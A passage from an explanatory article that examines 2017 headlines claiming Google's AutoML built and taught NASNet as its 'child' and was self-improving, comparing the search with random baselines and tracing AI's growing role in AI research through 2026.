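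Progress since then has been slow. In May 2026, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, a ranking of published results, listed CoCa first, with 91.0%. CoCa is a human-designed Google model from 2022, and its error rate of 9% is about half of NASNet's 17.3%. SigLIP2 scored 85% without any training on ImageNet's labelled photos, by matching each picture to the names of the classes. That was the best result for a model of this kind in Wizwand's *Classification on ImageNet-1k (val) (Top-1 Accuracy)*, a table from March 2026, and 2.3 points higher than the score NASNet got after training on 1.2 million of the labelled photos.

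One reason for the slowdown is that many of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous. For example, a photo may show a desk, a keyboard and a mug, but the dataset accepts only one of them as correct. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues) says that the best models already exceed 95% under improved labels and that top-1 accuracy is no longer a sufficient measure of progress. A network that scores 91% on the original labels may therefore be wrong on far fewer than 9% of the images.

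### A better AI in general?

Alphr called NASNet "more capable than any AI built by human hands" in its opening sentence. No benchmark could have supported this in 2017, because NASNet had only one ability. The ImageNet version can only score a photo against the 1,000 classes it was trained on, so one of those classes gets the top score even if the photo shows something else.

NASNet could not translate a sentence, play a game or answer a question about a photo it had labelled, though other programs of the time could do each of these.

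## Did an AI build another AI, and was it a child?

The headlines also made claims about where NASNet came from: an AI had built it, and NASNet was that AI's child. These words, along with October's "replicate itself" and talk of self-improvement, run together five different things:

- Designing a network means choosing its architecture.
- Training a network means adjusting its weights.
- Copying a network means duplicating it, architecture and weights included.
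- Reproducing means making offspring of the same kind, which can have offspring of their own.
- Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves the system that does the improving, so that gains can compound.

Software partly designed NASNet. Software also trained it, as it does every neural network, but the supposed parent played no part in the training. The other three did not happen.

### Who designed NASNet

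Zoph and colleagues called the overall layout of their networks "manually predetermined". All of the controller's decisions fell inside the two cells.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the task, with accuracy as the only goal | Researchers |
| Listing the 13 operations and fixing five blocks per cell | Researchers |
| Deciding how to stack the cells | Researchers |
| Choosing each block's inputs, operations and combining step | Controller |
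| Training and scoring 20,000 candidates | Ordinary software, to the researchers' recipe |
| Setting the number of repeats and filters in the final networks | Researchers |
| Writing the training recipe for the final networks | Researchers |
| Setting the final weights | Training software, from labelled images |

Many of the human decisions came from trial and error. The researchers ran small experiments to settle on a search space before starting the large search. They found that separate designs for the normal and reduction cells worked better than one design for both. They also found that depthwise-separable convolution, which uses less computation because it filters each channel of the image separately and then mixes the results, worked better when applied twice in a row. So the software inserted two whenever the controller picked one.

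The researchers also ran several searches, and they had to think of the variations and pick a winner. The runners-up, NASNet-B and NASNet-C, came from slightly different search spaces, with four blocks per cell and some extra ways of combining results. Without cutout, they mislabelled 3.73% and 3.59% of CIFAR-10's test images, against 3.41% for the small NASNet-A, though both networks were also slightly smaller.

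In Google's November post, Zoph and colleagues wrote, "We redesigned the search space so that AutoML could find the best layer". Most retellings kept the part about AutoML finding the best layer and left out that the researchers had redesigned the search space.

### Would chance have done as well?

One way to measure the controller's contribution is to compare it with random search, in which every option at every step is equally likely and the scores of earlier candidates don't affect later ones. Zoph and colleagues ran this test with the same amount of computing. The controller's best design was more than one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best random one, a difference of at least 50 of the 5,000 validation images. The controller's best five designs and best 25 were also more accurate on average, so its lead didn't depend on one lucky design.

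However, they measured this gap after only 20 epochs and gave no figure for the random designs after full training. The paper calls the controller's best design "significantly better" in one part, but elsewhere it calls random search only "slightly worse" and "a difficult baseline to beat". They attributed random search's strong results to a well-constructed search space. If people have already removed most of the bad options, a design drawn at random will often be decent because of their work.

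In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) argued that the field had compared its methods with random searches that were too weak. Some earlier papers had used only one random design for comparison, or 24. Li and Talwalkar tested two stronger versions of random search on CIFAR-10. The first trained many random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated the cut. It tested more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days, and the winner had an average error of 3.03%. In the second version, all the random designs shared one set of weights, and the winner averaged 2.85%. DARTS, a leading search method, averaged 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar reran it. The 0.07-point difference between DARTS and the second version is smaller than the variation they saw when they trained the same design several times.

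Random search was less reliable than that one figure suggests. Over six complete runs, the second version's winners had average error rates between 2.85% and 3.00%. The study used the search space of DARTS, so it was not a rerun of NASNet, and Google had not released the code for its own search. The small NASNet had an error rate of 2.65% with a similar training technique, 0.2 points lower than the best random result, and it had fewer weights. But its search used 2,000 GPU-days, about 200 times as much computing as the random search.

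Bender, Liu and colleagues at Google, including Le, offered a partial reply in *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* (2020). They compared efficient search methods with random search on ImageNet and COCO, using a series of larger and harder search spaces. The advantage of guided search varied with the problem but was substantial on some large, realistic tasks, as one would expect if random search does well mainly where people have already narrowed the options.

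So the NASNet controller did improve the results, though it is unclear how much of its lead would have remained after full training. A good part of the success was due to the search space.

### The best case for "built"

The controller chose among options that people had defined, but this can still count as design, since human designers also work with parts that others invented. SENet, which tied with NASNet on ImageNet, is an existing human design with one new component, and people still credit its designers with designing it.

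The controller's designs were also new, and nobody at Google drew NASNet's cells. ResNet, the older human design, owed much of its success to residual connections, or skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The researchers tried inserting such connections between NASNet's cells by hand, but they didn't help. Zoph and colleagues attributed this to the networks having learned skip connections on their own. People had made these connections possible by including the identity operation and letting a cell use the output of the cell before last, but the search determined where to put them.

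Le said that an earlier search "found something we didn't know about". His May 2017 post with Zoph describes a possible example. Their search for a cell to process text produced one that multiplied two signals together at a point where human designs rarely did. Human designers had recently proposed a simpler form of the same idea and given reasons it should help.

It is therefore fair to say that software designed the repeating parts of NASNet, skilled work that experts used to do by hand. Saying it "built" NASNet goes further, because that suggests the software also set the goal, laid out the network and trained it to recognize images.

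### Who taught it?

Several accounts said that the parent taught the child. Tech Monitor described a system that "puts together and trains an entirely new neural network". This is defensible if "system" means everything Google ran, including the ordinary training software, but wrong if it means the controller, the network that the stories called the parent.

During the search, each child learned by comparing its guesses with labels 900,000 times, once for each of 45,000 images in each of 20 epochs. The controller received none of these comparisons. It received the child's score after the child's training was over, so the score could change only the next proposals, and only the controller learned from it.

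The finished ImageNet network had even less to do with the controller, because its training started from scratch after the search had ended. NASNet learned from photographs that people had labelled.

At the time, a Slashdot reader imagined the parent telling the child whether it was right or wrong. Another commenter replied that "It doesn't work that way" and that each network learns on its own. This is right, but the commenter also said that the parent set the number of layers and details of the training, when Google's researchers had chosen these.

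### A copy or a child?

A neural network is a file that any computer can copy. For Google's software to "replicate itself" in a more interesting sense, the controller would have had to design another controller, but the NASNet search space contains none. The controller's running memory depends on a loop that feeds earlier results back in at every step. A block in a NASNet cell can use only grids that already exist, so no series of 50 choices describes a network with such a loop, and a longer search would not have produced one.

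NASNet can't reproduce either, for a related reason. It outputs only scores for labels, which can't describe a network, so it can't propose children of its own. Sterility alone might not rule out calling NASNet a child, since a mule is sterile and is still the offspring of a horse and a donkey. But a mule carries genes that also shaped its parents, while NASNet inherited no weights from the controller and has a different design from the controller's, so the controller is more like its architect than its parent.

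Tech Monitor's article shows how easily the "child" metaphor misleads. It opened with *Blade Runner 2049* and an AI capable of reproduction, and it described NASNet, the "child", as a programme that "automates the design of ML models" and can produce small neural networks. That is a description of AutoML, the "parent". Attributing AutoML's function to NASNet made the child seem able to reproduce, as the comparison with the film required.

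### Was it improving itself?

The same Slashdot comment that corrected the story about teaching also claimed that Google was "using AutoML to design a better AutoML" and had taken another step toward the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress escapes human control. A 2018 description of AutoML used the phrase "recursively self-improving". Neither claim was true, though either would have mattered far more than a record on ImageNet.

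The claim is partly true, because the controller did get better at proposing cells through a loop of proposals and scores. But the loop improved only the controller's choices within a fixed list of options. It didn't change the list, the rule for updating the controller or the way the child networks trained, and at most it could find the best design in the researchers' search space. Similarly, a chess program that improves by playing thousands of games doesn't get better at writing chess programs.

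The 2016 search produced a text-processing cell that outperformed the LSTM on a standard language test. The controller was itself an LSTM, so Google's researchers could have rebuilt it with the new cell and checked whether it searched better. The NASNet paper, a year later, reports no such experiment, and its controller was still an LSTM. Zoph and colleagues estimated that the search became about seven times as efficient between the two projects, but that improvement came from changes people made.

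A commenter in the online forum thread *neural nets designing neural nets* had already reached this conclusion about the 2016 results. The commenter wrote that the extra training had achieved little more than "grad-student descent", a joke about students tuning networks by hand, and called the work interesting but "not necessarily what I would call self-improving AI".

### AI's part in building AI in 2025 and 2026

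AI now does much more of the work of building AI than it did in 2017, and experts disagree about what this means. According to *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop, some observers think fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The NASNet search fits the second view well, but some newer cases don't.

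Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the system most similar to the 2017 search. It also proposes candidates, scores them automatically and builds on the best, and people still define what counts as a good score. But Gemini, Google's large language model, generates the candidates as changes to working computer code, so no one has to list the options in advance. Unlike NASNet's search, AlphaEvolve also slightly improved the process that makes its own successors. It sped up part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which Google DeepMind said cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That is a real instance of the loop, though a 1% saving is far too small to set off compounding gains.

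By 2026 Google was using AI beyond special projects. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model released that October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved.

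The two findings are compatible because writing code is only part of research, and the share of code an AI writes doesn't measure its share of the decisions. In NASNet, an extreme example, the controller made every choice inside the cells, but the researchers still decided most of what mattered. In 2026, by contrast, the AI works on all parts of the project, including the software that trains the next model.

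Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic in November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. This meaning is looser than the one in the list above, since it requires AI to help but doesn't require the gains to compound. By that standard the claim is plausible, though it would not have been true of NASNet, which didn't help anyone build a better controller. But about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The safety report is better evidence than an interview about whether progress has sped up, because it was written to assess that question.

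In 2017 the researchers fixed the division of work in advance. The controller could only fill in cells, so when NASNet needed a better training technique, the researchers invented ScheduledDropPath themselves. Models that write code have no such limit, and their share of the research may keep growing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.
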